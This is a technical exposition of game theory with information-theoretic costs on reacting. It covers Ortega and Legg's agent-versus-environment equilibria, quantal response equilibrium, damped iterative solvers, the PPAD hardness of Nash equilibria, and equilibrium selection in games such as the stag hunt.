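An agent can follow this rule without calculating the probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that draws an action from the default and accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x) - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. Suppose $\alpha = 10$, arm 1 pays 48 per cent of the time and arm 2 pays 52 per cent. The agent always accepts arm 2 and accepts arm 1 with probability $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$. A higher $\alpha$ leads to more rejections and so a longer search.

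### Equilibrium

Together, the two best responses define a function that maps a profile $(P(X), P(Z))$ to the profile of best responses to it. Ortega and Legg define an equilibrium as a fixed point of this function. At a fixed point, neither player could do better, after costs, by changing only its own strategy.

An equilibrium always exists. The expected utilities vary continuously with the other side's probabilities, the exponentials vary continuously with the expected utilities, and $N_X$ and $N_Z$ are never zero, so the function is continuous. It maps the set of strategy profiles into itself, and that set is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Nash's first proof needed Kakutani's theorem because a player in an ordinary game can have many best responses, but here the costs ensure that each player has only one.

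If the environment is hostile, there is only one equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves a similar result for zero-sum games on networks by taking logarithms of the equilibrium equations, and the same steps work here. Let $P$ and $P'$ be two equilibria. Take logarithms of the agent's best response in each, subtract one from the other, multiply by $P(x) - P'(x)$ and sum over $x$. The constants cancel, leaving

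$$D(P(X)\,\|\,P'(X)) + D(P'(X)\,\|\,P(X)) = \alpha\Delta,$$

$$\Delta = \sum_{x,z}(P(x)-P'(x))(P(z)-P'(z))\,U(x,z).$$

For the environment, the same steps give a sum of divergences equal to $\beta\Delta$. Divergences are never negative, so $\Delta \geq 0$ because $\alpha$ is positive, and $\Delta \leq 0$ because $\beta$ is negative. Therefore $\Delta$ is zero, so all the divergences are zero and the two equilibria are the same.

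*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes using such games to train language models. Two policies compete to produce the answer that people prefer, and each receives a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. This is the objective $J$ with $\beta = -\alpha$, and the training methods the paper discusses are all meant to reach the game's unique equilibrium.

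The proof fails if $\beta$ is positive, because $\Delta$ can then be positive too. For example, in a friendly slot machine with even defaults on both sides and $\alpha = \beta = 2.75$, both players choose arm 1 with probability 0.9 in one equilibrium, arm 2 with probability 0.9 in another, and each arm with equal probability in a third.

*The Consensus Game* (2023) has the same difficulty. A generator writes answers, a discriminator labels them correct or incorrect, and both are rewarded when they agree. But they can agree on a mistake, for example by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect when the reverse is true. Penalizing each player for departing from its initial policy makes such equilibria less likely.

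### Every action has the same net payoff

The logarithm of the agent's best response is $\log P(x) = \log Q(x) + \alpha U(x) - \log N_X$. Rearranging gives

$$\alpha U(x) - \log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \log N_X.$$

Ortega and Legg call the left side the *net payoff* of action $x$. The right side doesn't depend on $x$, so every action that the default allows has the same net payoff. The same is true of the environment, with $\beta$, $z$ and $N_Z$ in place of $\alpha$, $x$ and $N_X$.

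In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player who randomises must get the same expected payoff from each action in the mix. Here these payoffs can differ. The agent takes a better action more often than it would by default, up to the point where the extra penalty for departing from the default cancels the advantage.

Suppose an agent with an even default and $\alpha = 10$ plays against machine D, for which $\beta = -2$ and the default is $(0.4, 0.6)$. In equilibrium the agent pulls arm 1 with probability 0.416, and the machine places the reward there with probability 0.483. For the agent, the net payoffs are

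$$\text{arm 1: } 4.83 - \log\frac{0.416}{0.5} \approx 5.01, \qquad \text{arm 2: } 5.17 - \log\frac{0.584}{0.5} \approx 5.01.$$

Both of the machine's net payoffs are about $-1.02$. The agent wins 50.3 per cent of the time.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) shows that a player with a KL penalty acts as if an imaginary opponent were reducing the utility of each action. The reduction is largest for the actions whose probability the player has raised most above the default. At the optimum, every action has the same utility after the reduction, which is the indifference result again.

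### What happens as alpha and beta grow

As the penalty for reacting shrinks, the equilibrium approaches an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The agent's best response maximizes expected utility minus the penalty, so switching to another strategy can raise expected utility by no more than that strategy's penalty. This penalty is at most $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{q}$, where $q$ is the smallest probability in the agent's default. With an even default over $m$ actions, the bound is $(\log m)/\alpha$. For two arms, this is 0.07 at $\alpha = 10$ and below 0.001 at $\alpha = 1000$. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses a bound of this kind to show that such equilibria are approximate Nash equilibria.

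The same argument works for the environment with $|\beta|$ in place of $\alpha$. The profile is therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the game without costs, with epsilon equal to the larger of the two bounds. When $\alpha$ and $|\beta|$ both grow without limit, epsilon shrinks to zero, so any profile that the equilibria approach is an exact Nash equilibrium of that game. The game is zero-sum if $\beta$ is negative, since the environment's payoff is then $-U$, and common-interest if $\beta$ is positive, since both players then receive $U$.

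Some Nash equilibria are not limits of this kind. For example, if $U$ is the same for every pair of actions, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, but the players stay at their defaults however large $\alpha$ and $\beta$ become.

If only $\alpha$ grows, the result is a fully flexible agent facing a limited environment. For machines with the default $(0.4, 0.6)$, the equilibria are:

| $\beta$ | Agent pulls arm 1 | Machine rewards arm 1 | Agent wins |
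|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −20 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent needs to randomise only if $\beta$ is below about −0.41. At higher values, the machine can't shift the reward away from arm 2 enough to make arm 1 worth pulling. Below −0.41, the agent pulls arm 2 more often than arm 1, by just enough to make the machine place the reward evenly between them. This difference shrinks as the machine gets better at reacting.

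In the hostile case, it also makes no difference to $J$ which player chooses first:

$$\max_{P(X)}\min_{P(Z)} J = \min_{P(Z)}\max_{P(X)} J.$$

This follows from a version of the minimax theorem for functions that are concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's. But the equality holds for $J$, which includes the machine's cost, and not for the agent's winnings alone. An agent that commits to pulling arm 1 with probability 0.45 against machine D wins 50.5 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent that a fully flexible agent wins in equilibrium.

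In *Thermal Min-Max Games*, Ichikawa (2026) models a game in which one player draws a strategy first and the other responds, each with its own inverse temperature. Taking the second player's inverse temperature to infinity, and then the first player's, recovers the value of the ordinary zero-sum game.

### Costs as limits on information

Ortega, Braun and colleagues justify the KL cost by treating deliberation as a search. An agent draws options at random until one falls in a target set. This takes $1/r$ draws on average if the set has probability $r$. They require the cost of a search to vary continuously with $r$, to fall as $r$ rises, and to add up when the agent searches in stages. Only a multiple of $-\log r$ meets these conditions. Applying it to a change in choice probabilities gives the KL cost.

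Ortega and Legg connect the costs to an *information channel* through which the players anticipate each other. Let $D$ stand for everything that informs the two players, and let $P(X)$ and $P(Z)$ be the strategies that they adopt after learning it. The defaults are then the players' average behaviour over all the values that $D$ might take. Averaging $J$ in the same way turns each divergence into a mutual information:

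$$\mathbb{E}_D[J] = \mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha} I(X;D) - \frac{1}{\beta} I(Z;D).$$

The inverse temperatures now control how much of the shared information each player uses.

For example, suppose both players in the friendly machine with $\alpha = \beta = 2.75$ see a coin toss. After heads they play the equilibrium that favours arm 1, and after tails they play the one that favours arm 2. Someone who didn't see the coin would find that each player chooses evenly between the arms, as the defaults specify. But the players' choices match 82 per cent of the time instead of 50, and each choice gives about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

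This interpretation requires the players' strategies to vary with $D$. A hostile machine with fixed payoffs has only one equilibrium, so learning $D$ would not change either player's strategy. Their average behaviour would be that equilibrium, which usually differs from the defaults. The defaults could be averages in such a game only if the payoffs varied with $D$.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay study a single decision maker whose payoffs do vary. The decision maker can learn about the payoffs but loses utility in proportion to the information gained, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions asked. The best strategy has the same exponential form as the agent's best response. However, the default must now equal the decision maker's average choice probabilities, so the modeller can no longer pick it freely. These probabilities depend on prior beliefs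 and on the utility lost per unit of information.

### What the model leaves out

Because $J$ has only one utility function, the environment can only try to raise the agent's payoff or lower it. This rules out many ordinary opponents. In the earlier example, a bystander gives Alice two extra pennies when both players show heads. Bob doesn't pay for these, so he has no special reason to avoid that outcome, and in the Nash equilibrium Alice still shows heads half the time. With a negative $\beta$, the model would treat Bob as wanting to deny Alice the extra pennies too, and as $\alpha$ and $|\beta|$ grow, it would predict that Alice shows heads only a third of the time.

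If the environment prefers some of its own moves whatever the agent does, the default $Q(Z)$ can also represent that preference by giving those moves more weight.

The model also covers only one round, and Ortega and Legg leave longer sequences to future work. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, had earlier used KL penalties for a two-step problem in which the environment moves after seeing the agent's action. If the environment is slightly hostile, the agent should value each action at roughly its expected utility minus a multiple of the variance, so hostility has the same effect as risk aversion. In the limit of extreme hostility, the agent should judge each action by its worst outcome.

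$\alpha$, $\beta$ and the defaults are set outside the model, so the players can't decide to deliberate for longer. They do react more strongly when more is at stake, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But this is only true when divergence from the defaults is penalized. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) instead caps the average divergence, so a player who has reached the cap can't react any further, however high the stakes.

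Ortega, Braun and colleagues point out a problem with letting the agent choose its own limits. Weighing the resources that deliberation uses takes resources too, so the agent would have to weigh those as well, and so on without end. They suppose instead that the agent tries to maximise its utility and runs out of resources at a point it can't foresee. To an outside observer, the agent then looks as if it had been trading utility against resources all along.

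### Separate payoffs and quantal response equilibrium

The restriction on the environment's goals disappears if each side has its own payoff function. Write $u_A(x,z)$ for the agent's payoff and $u_B(x,z)$ for the environment's, and let both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be positive. The best responses become

$$P(x) \propto Q(x)\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_z P(z)u_A(x,z)\Big), \qquad P(z) \propto Q(z)\exp\Big(\beta\sum_x P(x)u_B(x,z)\Big).$$

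A friendly environment now has $u_B = u_A$, and a hostile one has $u_B = -u_A$. If the defaults are uniform, a fixed point of these equations is a *logit quantal response equilibrium*.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the general idea, starting from players who make errors. In the definition given by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, $\pi_{ij}(\sigma)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff from action $j$ when the others follow the profile $\sigma$. The player sees this payoff with a random error $\mu_i\varepsilon_{ij}$ added, and picks the action that looks best. The errors average zero and are independent across players. The profile is a quantal response equilibrium if, for every player and action,

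$$\sigma_i(j) = \Pr\big[\pi_{ij}(\sigma) + \mu_i\varepsilon_{ij} \geq \pi_{ik}(\sigma) + \mu_i\varepsilon_{ik} \text{ for all } k\big].$$

The probabilities on the left determine the expected payoffs on the right, so this is again a fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem again shows that one exists. If the errors are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, $\sigma_i(j)$ is proportional to $e^{\pi_{ij}/\mu_i}$, which is the exponential best response with an even default and $\alpha = 1/\mu_i$.

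Other assumptions lead to the same formula. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) describes players who maximise their payoff plus a bonus for randomness, and Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality*, derive the formula from the effort of carrying out a choice. An analyst who sees only the choice probabilities can't tell which explanation is right.

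In the game with the bystander, with even defaults and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, Alice shows heads about 60 per cent of the time and Bob about 40 per cent, compared with 50 and 33 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. Alice now responds to her own bonus because she can randomise without being exactly indifferent between heads and tails.

This flexibility can make the theory impossible to test. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if the analyst can choose the error distribution freely, any behaviour in any game fits some quantal response equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues give an example with one player and two options worth 1 and 2. If the errors are usually small for one option and occasionally very negative for the other, the player can choose the worse option almost every time.

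They respond by restricting how choices may depend on payoffs. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs, raising an action's payoff must make it more likely, and an action with a higher payoff must be more likely than one with a lower payoff. In the bystander's game, these conditions require Alice to show heads at least half the time and Bob to show heads between a third and half the time. Only a twelfth of all strategy profiles meet both requirements, so data from this game could contradict the theory even if the analyst doesn't know $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

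## Computing the equilibrium and choosing among several

Each player's best-response formula contains the other player's strategy, so an analyst has to solve the two formulas together. Ortega and Legg start both players at their default strategies and repeatedly move each a little way towards its best response until the strategies stop changing.

### The damped iteration

The method keeps a score for every action, $L(x)$ for the agent and $L(z)$ for the environment. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, and start at $\log Q(x)$ and $\log Q(z)$. A learning rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the steps. Each round goes as follows:

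1. Move the agent's scores towards those of its best response: $L(x) \leftarrow (1-\eta)L(x) + \eta\big(\log Q(x) + \alpha\sum_z P(z)U(x,z)\big)$.
2. Take exponentials and divide by their sum to get the agent's new strategy $P(X)$.
3. Move the environment's scores in the same way, using the agent's new strategy: $L(z) \leftarrow (1-\eta)L(z) + \eta\big(\log Q(z) + \beta\sum_x P(x)U(x,z)\big)$.
4. Convert these scores into the new $P(Z)$.

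If the scores stop changing, they equal the expressions in the large brackets, so each strategy is a best response to the other and the profile is an equilibrium.

Ortega and Legg suggest either a small constant learning rate or one that shrinks over time. A shrinking rate must fall slowly enough that its values sum to infinity, which lets the players move as far as they need to, but fast enough that the squares of those values have a finite sum. A rate of $1/t$ in round $t$ meets both conditions.

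### A hostile machine

One of their examples is a two-armed machine with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -10$. The utility is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, as for the four slot machines. The defaults are $Q(X) = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q(Z) = (0.1, 0.9)$. If both players kept to these defaults, the agent would mostly pull arm 1, the reward would mostly be behind arm 2, and the agent would win 18 per cent of the time.

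Let $p$ be the probability that the agent pulls arm 1 and $q$ the probability that the reward is there. In equilibrium,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log 9 + 10(2q-1), \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = -\log 9 - 10(2p-1).$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.416$ and $q \approx 0.373$. As a check, substituting $q = 0.3732$ into the right side of the first equation gives $2.197 - 2.536 = -0.339$, so $p = 0.416$. The equilibrium strategies are about $P(X) = (0.42, 0.58)$ and $P(Z) = (0.37, 0.63)$, and the agent wins 52 per cent of the time. The agent favours arm 2, against its default, because the penalty for reacting stops the machine from moving enough of the reward away from it.

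The iteration spirals towards this point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's probability of pulling arm 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.14 in seven rounds, rises to 0.59 by round 13, and is within 0.01 of its final value after 50 rounds.

Without damping ($\eta = 1$), both players switch fully to their best responses at each step and never converge, repeating the same cycle as the two perfect predictors in matching pennies. Near the equilibrium of this example, the iteration converges only if the learning rate is below about 0.35.

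### Why plain gradient steps are brittle

A more obvious method is to nudge the agent's probabilities in the direction that raises the objective $J$ fastest and the environment's in the direction that lowers it fastest. Ortega and Legg found this numerically brittle.

One problem appears even without costs. Write $u = 2p-1$ and $v = 2q-1$ for how far each player leans towards arm 1. The agent wins with probability $(1+uv)/2$, so a gradient step changes $u$ to $u + sv$ and $v$ to $v - su$ for some step size $s$. The squared distance from the even split, which is the equilibrium without costs, becomes

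$$(u+sv)^2 + (v-su)^2 = (1+s^2)(u^2+v^2).$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium, however small $s$ is. Each player moves in the right direction for the other's current position, but the other moves at the same time.

The costs pull the players back towards their defaults, but they make the equilibrium hard to compute with gradient steps when $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is close to zero, which is where Ortega and Legg had most difficulty. The curvature of the agent's cost is $1/(\alpha P(x))$, which is 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and $P(x) = 0.1$, so a gradient step of ordinary size badly overshoots. The damped iteration multiplies utilities by $\alpha$ instead of dividing costs by it, so a small $\alpha$ just keeps the agent near its default.

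In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) study an update that is algebraically the same, except that both players move at once. They call it magnetic mirror descent and call the default the "magnet". For zero-sum games in which both sides have the same cost of reacting ($\beta = -\alpha$), they prove that the update converges to the unique equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. Each step multiplies the remaining KL divergence by at most $1-\eta$. Their guarantee is cautious. In the hostile example, it covers learning rates up to about 0.01, the rate that Ortega and Legg used.

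### One equilibrium or three

A hostile machine leads to a single equilibrium, as proved earlier using KL divergences. With two arms, this is because the agent's best response rises with $q$ and the machine's falls as $p$ rises, so the two curves can cross only once.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) works backwards from how two opponents play to infer their payoffs and temperatures. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, taking logarithms of the equilibrium equations gives $m+n-2$ linear constraints. A two-armed machine gives only two constraints on four payoffs, so the analyst needs other information about the payoffs to determine them.

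If the machine is friendly, both curves rise and can cross more than once. With even defaults, the equilibrium conditions are

$$u = \tanh\frac{\alpha v}{2}, \qquad v = \tanh\frac{\beta u}{2}.$$

The even split, $u = v = 0$, is always a solution. Substituting one equation into the other gives $u$ as a function of itself. Because $\tanh$ has slope 1 at zero and flattens on both sides, the curve of this function has slope $\alpha\beta/4$ at zero and flattens away from it. If $\alpha\beta$ is at most 4, the curve meets the diagonal only at zero, so the even split is the only equilibrium. If $\alpha\beta$ is above 4, there are two more equilibria, one favouring each arm. At $\alpha = \beta = 3$, both players choose the favoured arm with probability 0.93 in these equilibria.

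The even split is the worst of the three equilibria for both players, with $J = 0.50$ compared with about 0.58 for the others, but each player is still best-responding. If the machine places the reward evenly, both arms give the reward equally often, so an agent that leaves its default incurs a penalty and gains nothing. The same is true of the machine. The iteration stays at the even split because it starts at the defaults, which are already an equilibrium. Shifting the starting point slightly to one side makes it move to a better equilibrium.

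Players can also coordinate on the worse arm. Suppose the reward is worth 1 behind arm 1 and 2 behind arm 2, with even defaults and $\alpha = \beta = 5$. In one equilibrium, both players choose arm 1 more than 99 per cent of the time and $J$ is about 0.73. In another, they almost always choose arm 2 and $J$ is about 1.72. If only the agent switched from the first equilibrium to arm 2, it would find the reward there less than once in a hundred pulls. If both players start with the same probability of choosing arm 1, the iteration ends at the worse equilibrium whenever that probability is above about 0.73.

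### Why variance matters

An agent maximizing its average payoff on a fixed slot machine can ignore how much each arm's payoff varies. Ortega and Legg tested whether this holds for a reactive machine. Their machine had four arms with roughly Gaussian payoffs. The means rose in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the best average was also the most predictable. The agent was highly flexible ($\alpha = 30$), and $\beta$ ranged from −3 to 3.

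Near $\beta = 0$, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. Against hostile machines, it spread its pulls over several arms. With friendly machines, it settled on a single arm, which had a higher variance when $\beta$ was larger.

The objective $J$ explains the pattern. If the agent always pulls an arm with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, shifting that arm's payoffs by $d$ has a KL divergence of $d^2/2\sigma^2$. Wide distributions are therefore cheaper to shift. The machine's best response is to shift the payoffs by $\beta\sigma^2$, which costs $\beta\sigma^2/2$, so the value of always pulling the arm is

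$$\mu + \beta\sigma^2 - \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2} = \mu + \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

For the most predictable arm this is $0.2 + 0.5\beta$, and for the most variable one it is $-0.2 + 2\beta$. The most variable arm, which has the worst average, becomes the best choice once $\beta$ passes about 0.27. Ortega and Legg cut off the tails of their distributions, which changes the exact numbers. In earlier work on such machines, Ortega and colleagues found that the arm with the highest variance is the best choice in the friendly limit.

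If the agent pulls arm $x$ with probability $p_x$ and the arms are independent, the value becomes

$$\sum_x p_x\mu_x + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_x p_x^2\sigma_x^2.$$

The squares reward putting everything on one arm when $\beta$ is positive, and penalise concentration, especially on variable arms, when it is negative. At $\beta = -2$, a fully flexible agent should pull the four arms about 8, 14, 26 and 52 per cent of the time, with the 52 per cent going to the most predictable arm.

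The formula ranks the options but doesn't guarantee that the players reach the best one. When $\beta$ is above 0.1, always pulling the same arm is an equilibrium for a fully flexible agent, whichever of the four arms it is, because the friendly machine raises that arm's value above the others'.

### A classifier against its data

In the last experiment, the agent is a classifier that divides 25 points on a grid into two classes with a straight line, and the environment chooses the correct labels. Each side picks from 625 parameter settings, and the utility is the number of points the agent classifies correctly. The agent starts with no preference among the settings, while the environment's default favours labels close to those of one particular line.

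Ortega and Legg first let the agent adapt to a fixed environment ($\alpha = 30$, $\beta = 0$). The agent made fewer mistakes on points far from the boundary. They then used the resulting strategies as new defaults, froze the agent and made the environment hostile. At $\beta = -0.1$ the environment shifted one class towards the agent's boundary, and at $\beta = -1$ it flipped the labels, so the classifier got nearly everything wrong.

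An agent that could react ($\alpha = 10$) did much better against the same environment ($\beta = -1$) by randomising its classifier slightly, which made a complete flip of the labels a poor reply. With a friendly environment ($\beta = 1$), both sides sharpened their choices until the boundary matched nearly all the labels.

The values of $\beta$ here aren't directly comparable to those for the slot machines, because utility runs up to 25 instead of 1. Setting $\beta = -1$ makes this environment about as reactive as $\beta = -25$ would if utility were the fraction of correct labels.

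### Larger zero-sum games

Linear programming finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game without costs. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) recounts how researchers found a provably fast way to solve linear programs. The older method, the simplex algorithm, can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that another method always finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

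Linear programming needs the whole payoff table. If the table is too large or unknown, two learning programs can play each other instead. A learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff it would have received by playing the best single action in every round. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round tends to zero against any opponent.

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that the average strategies of two such learners approach a Nash equilibrium. Let $g$ be Alice's average payoff, let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the two players' average strategies, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be their regrets. By the definition of regret,

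$$\max_a u(a, \bar b) - g = \frac{R_A}{T}, \qquad g - \min_b u(\bar a, b) = \frac{R_B}{T}.$$

Adding the two equations removes $g$:

$$\max_a u(a,\bar b) - \min_b u(\bar a, b) = \frac{R_A+R_B}{T}.$$

Alice's payoff from the average profile, $u(\bar a, \bar b)$, lies between these two extremes, so neither player can gain more than $(R_A+R_B)/T$ by switching. The averages therefore form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon equal to that bound. For standard learners the regrets grow like $\sqrt{T}$, so reducing epsilon tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Slivkins also describes specialised learners that need only about ten times as many.

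The learners only need to see the payoffs of the actions they take. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) use this in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* to rank AI systems by an equilibrium when filling in the whole table of test scores would be too expensive.

The guarantee is for the learners' average strategies, and their current strategies may keep circling. A common learner called Hedge adds a multiple of each action's latest payoff to that action's score, and nothing pulls the scores back. The damped iteration adds that pull, so its current strategies can settle. Sokota and colleagues tested their version on games including small forms of poker and liar's dice, where it performed about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard no-regret method for such games.

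If the game isn't zero-sum, no-regret play guarantees much less. The average distribution over *pairs* of actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. If a coordinator drew a pair of actions from this equilibrium and recommended one to each player, neither could gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation and always play some fixed action. Suppose Alice and Bob each earn 1 when they meet at arm 1, 2 when they meet at arm 2, and 0 otherwise, and they alternate between the two arms together. They each earn 1.5 per round on average, and neither has any regret, because always choosing arm 2 would have earned only 1. But each player's average strategy is an even split between the arms, and these strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium, because the best reply to an even split is to always choose arm 2.

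Zero-sum games can also be hard to solve when they have more than two players. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that when two teams of two play each other, closely approximating an equilibrium is already as hard as in general games, even if each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player interactions.

### Why general games are hard

For two players with arbitrary payoffs, the classic method is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which follows a path of candidate strategies until it reaches an equilibrium. It always finishes, but the path can be exponentially long.

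The complexity class PPAD captures this situation. Its defining problem can be pictured as a network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street in and one street out. You start at a junction with a street out but none in. The road can't go on for ever or loop back to the start, so it must end somewhere, and the problem is to find an end. A small program computes the neighbours of any junction, but the number of junctions is exponential in the size of the program. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works for all such networks.

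Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a four-player game is PPAD-complete, which means that the problem is in PPAD and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. They allowed a tiny error because equilibria of games with three or more players can involve irrational numbers. Two separate proofs soon extended the result to three players. Chen and Deng then proved that the two-player problem is also PPAD-complete, although many researchers had hoped it would be easier.

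The proofs turn a computation into a game. The players' probabilities represent the values in a circuit, and the payoffs are arranged so that the players are in equilibrium only if each value follows correctly from the ones before it. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) calls this a "gate-by-gate simulation" of the circuit. Finding an equilibrium therefore solves the original problem.

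*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why finding an equilibrium isn't NP-complete, the more familiar label for hard problems. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The essay also argues that if the existence of equilibria matters to economics, the difficulty of finding them does too.

Chen and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium remains PPAD-complete when epsilon shrinks like any fixed power of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With even defaults, separate payoffs between 0 and 1, and the same $\alpha$ for both players, the bound on epsilon for the equilibrium with costs of reacting is again $(\log n)/\alpha$. So if $\alpha$ grows like a power of $n$, a fast general method for finding these equilibria would give a fast method for every PPAD problem.

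Finding an approximate equilibrium is easier when epsilon is fixed. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that some approximate equilibrium uses only about $(\log n)/\epsilon^2$ actions per player, so a program can try all such mixtures. This takes roughly $n^{(\log n)/\epsilon^2}$ steps, which is less than exponential but impractical for most games. Golowich (2026) proved with the help of GPT-5.6, in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, that if two conjectures about PPAD hold, essentially nothing faster is possible over a wide range of epsilons.

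One of them is a version of the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. The original hypothesis held that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcast about the Topic* that an OpenAI model refuted the original in October 2026. That doesn't directly refute the PPAD version, but it is a reason to be less confident in lower bounds of this kind.

All these results concern the hardest games of a given size. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier proof that equilibria of random two-player games are easy to find. They also prove that slightly perturbing a hard game isn't enough to make it easy, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD quickly.

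### Choosing among equilibria

An analyst who finds several equilibria needs a reason to expect one of them rather than the others. The usual test case is the stag hunt, in which Alice and Bob can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4.

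*Payoff dominance* selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which here is stag. It assumes that each player trusts the other to reason the same way, and it selects nothing when the players prefer different equilibria.

*Risk dominance* favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. Alice should hunt stag only if she thinks Bob will do so with probability above 3/4, so if she thinks he is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, she should hunt hare. The formal rule, due to the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, takes the loss each player would suffer by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, multiplies the two losses, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The product is $1 \times 1$ for stag and $3 \times 3$ for hare, so the rule selects hare. Choosing this way assumes that doubt about the other player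 matters more than the shared gain.

Two other theories select hare here without assuming risk dominance. In a *global game*, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. A player whose reading makes stag look only slightly attractive worries that the other player's reading was worse, and players with better readings then have reason to worry too. The argument requires the players to follow a long chain of such reasoning, and for each action, some possible payoffs must make it best whatever the other player does.

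*Stochastic stability* needs much less reasoning. In a large population, people respond to what others have been doing and occasionally make mistakes. About a quarter of them must err at once to tip the population from stag to hare, but three quarters must err to tip it back, so over a very long period it hunts hare nearly all the time. This assumes that both mistakes are about equally likely and that there is enough time for such rare shifts to occur.

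Something other than payoffs may determine which equilibrium the players choose. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He called this kind of answer a *focal point*. It works only if the players share the associations that make one option stand out, so the payoff table alone isn't enough to identify it.

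In the model with penalties for reacting, another way to choose an equilibrium is to start at $\alpha = 0$, where both players follow their defaults, and track the equilibrium as $\alpha$ gradually rises. In the stag hunt with even defaults, the probability of hunting stag falls from 0.5 to about 0.06 by $\alpha = 1$ and then towards zero. If both defaults put more than 3/4 on stag, the procedure leads to stag. Choosing the defaults may therefore mean choosing the equilibrium, so the defaults need supporting evidence, such as records of how the players behave when they know little about each other.

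A homotopy method tracks an equilibrium while gradually changing the game. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes proofs that finding the particular equilibrium some of these methods reach is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe this is much harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

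## Checking whether one side responds to the other's commitment

The test for a Nash equilibrium holds the other side's strategy fixed, which can mislead a player whose opponent would notice a change and adjust to it.

In the game where a bystander gives Alice two extra pennies whenever both players show heads, for example, the Nash equilibrium is for Alice to show heads half the time and Bob a third of the time, and Alice earns a third of a penny per round. Suppose instead that Alice can announce a strategy and stick to it, and that Bob believes her. If she announces heads 49 per cent of the time, Bob should always show heads, because he wins when the pennies differ. Alice then earns $3 \times 0.49 - 0.51 = 0.96$ pennies per round, almost three times as much as before, and Bob earns 0.02 instead of nothing.

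This profile isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if Bob kept showing heads, Alice could earn 3 pennies per round by always showing heads too. But once Bob learned of the change, he would always show tails, and she would lose a penny every round. Advice that treated Bob's strategy as fixed would therefore lead Alice to give up a good arrangement.

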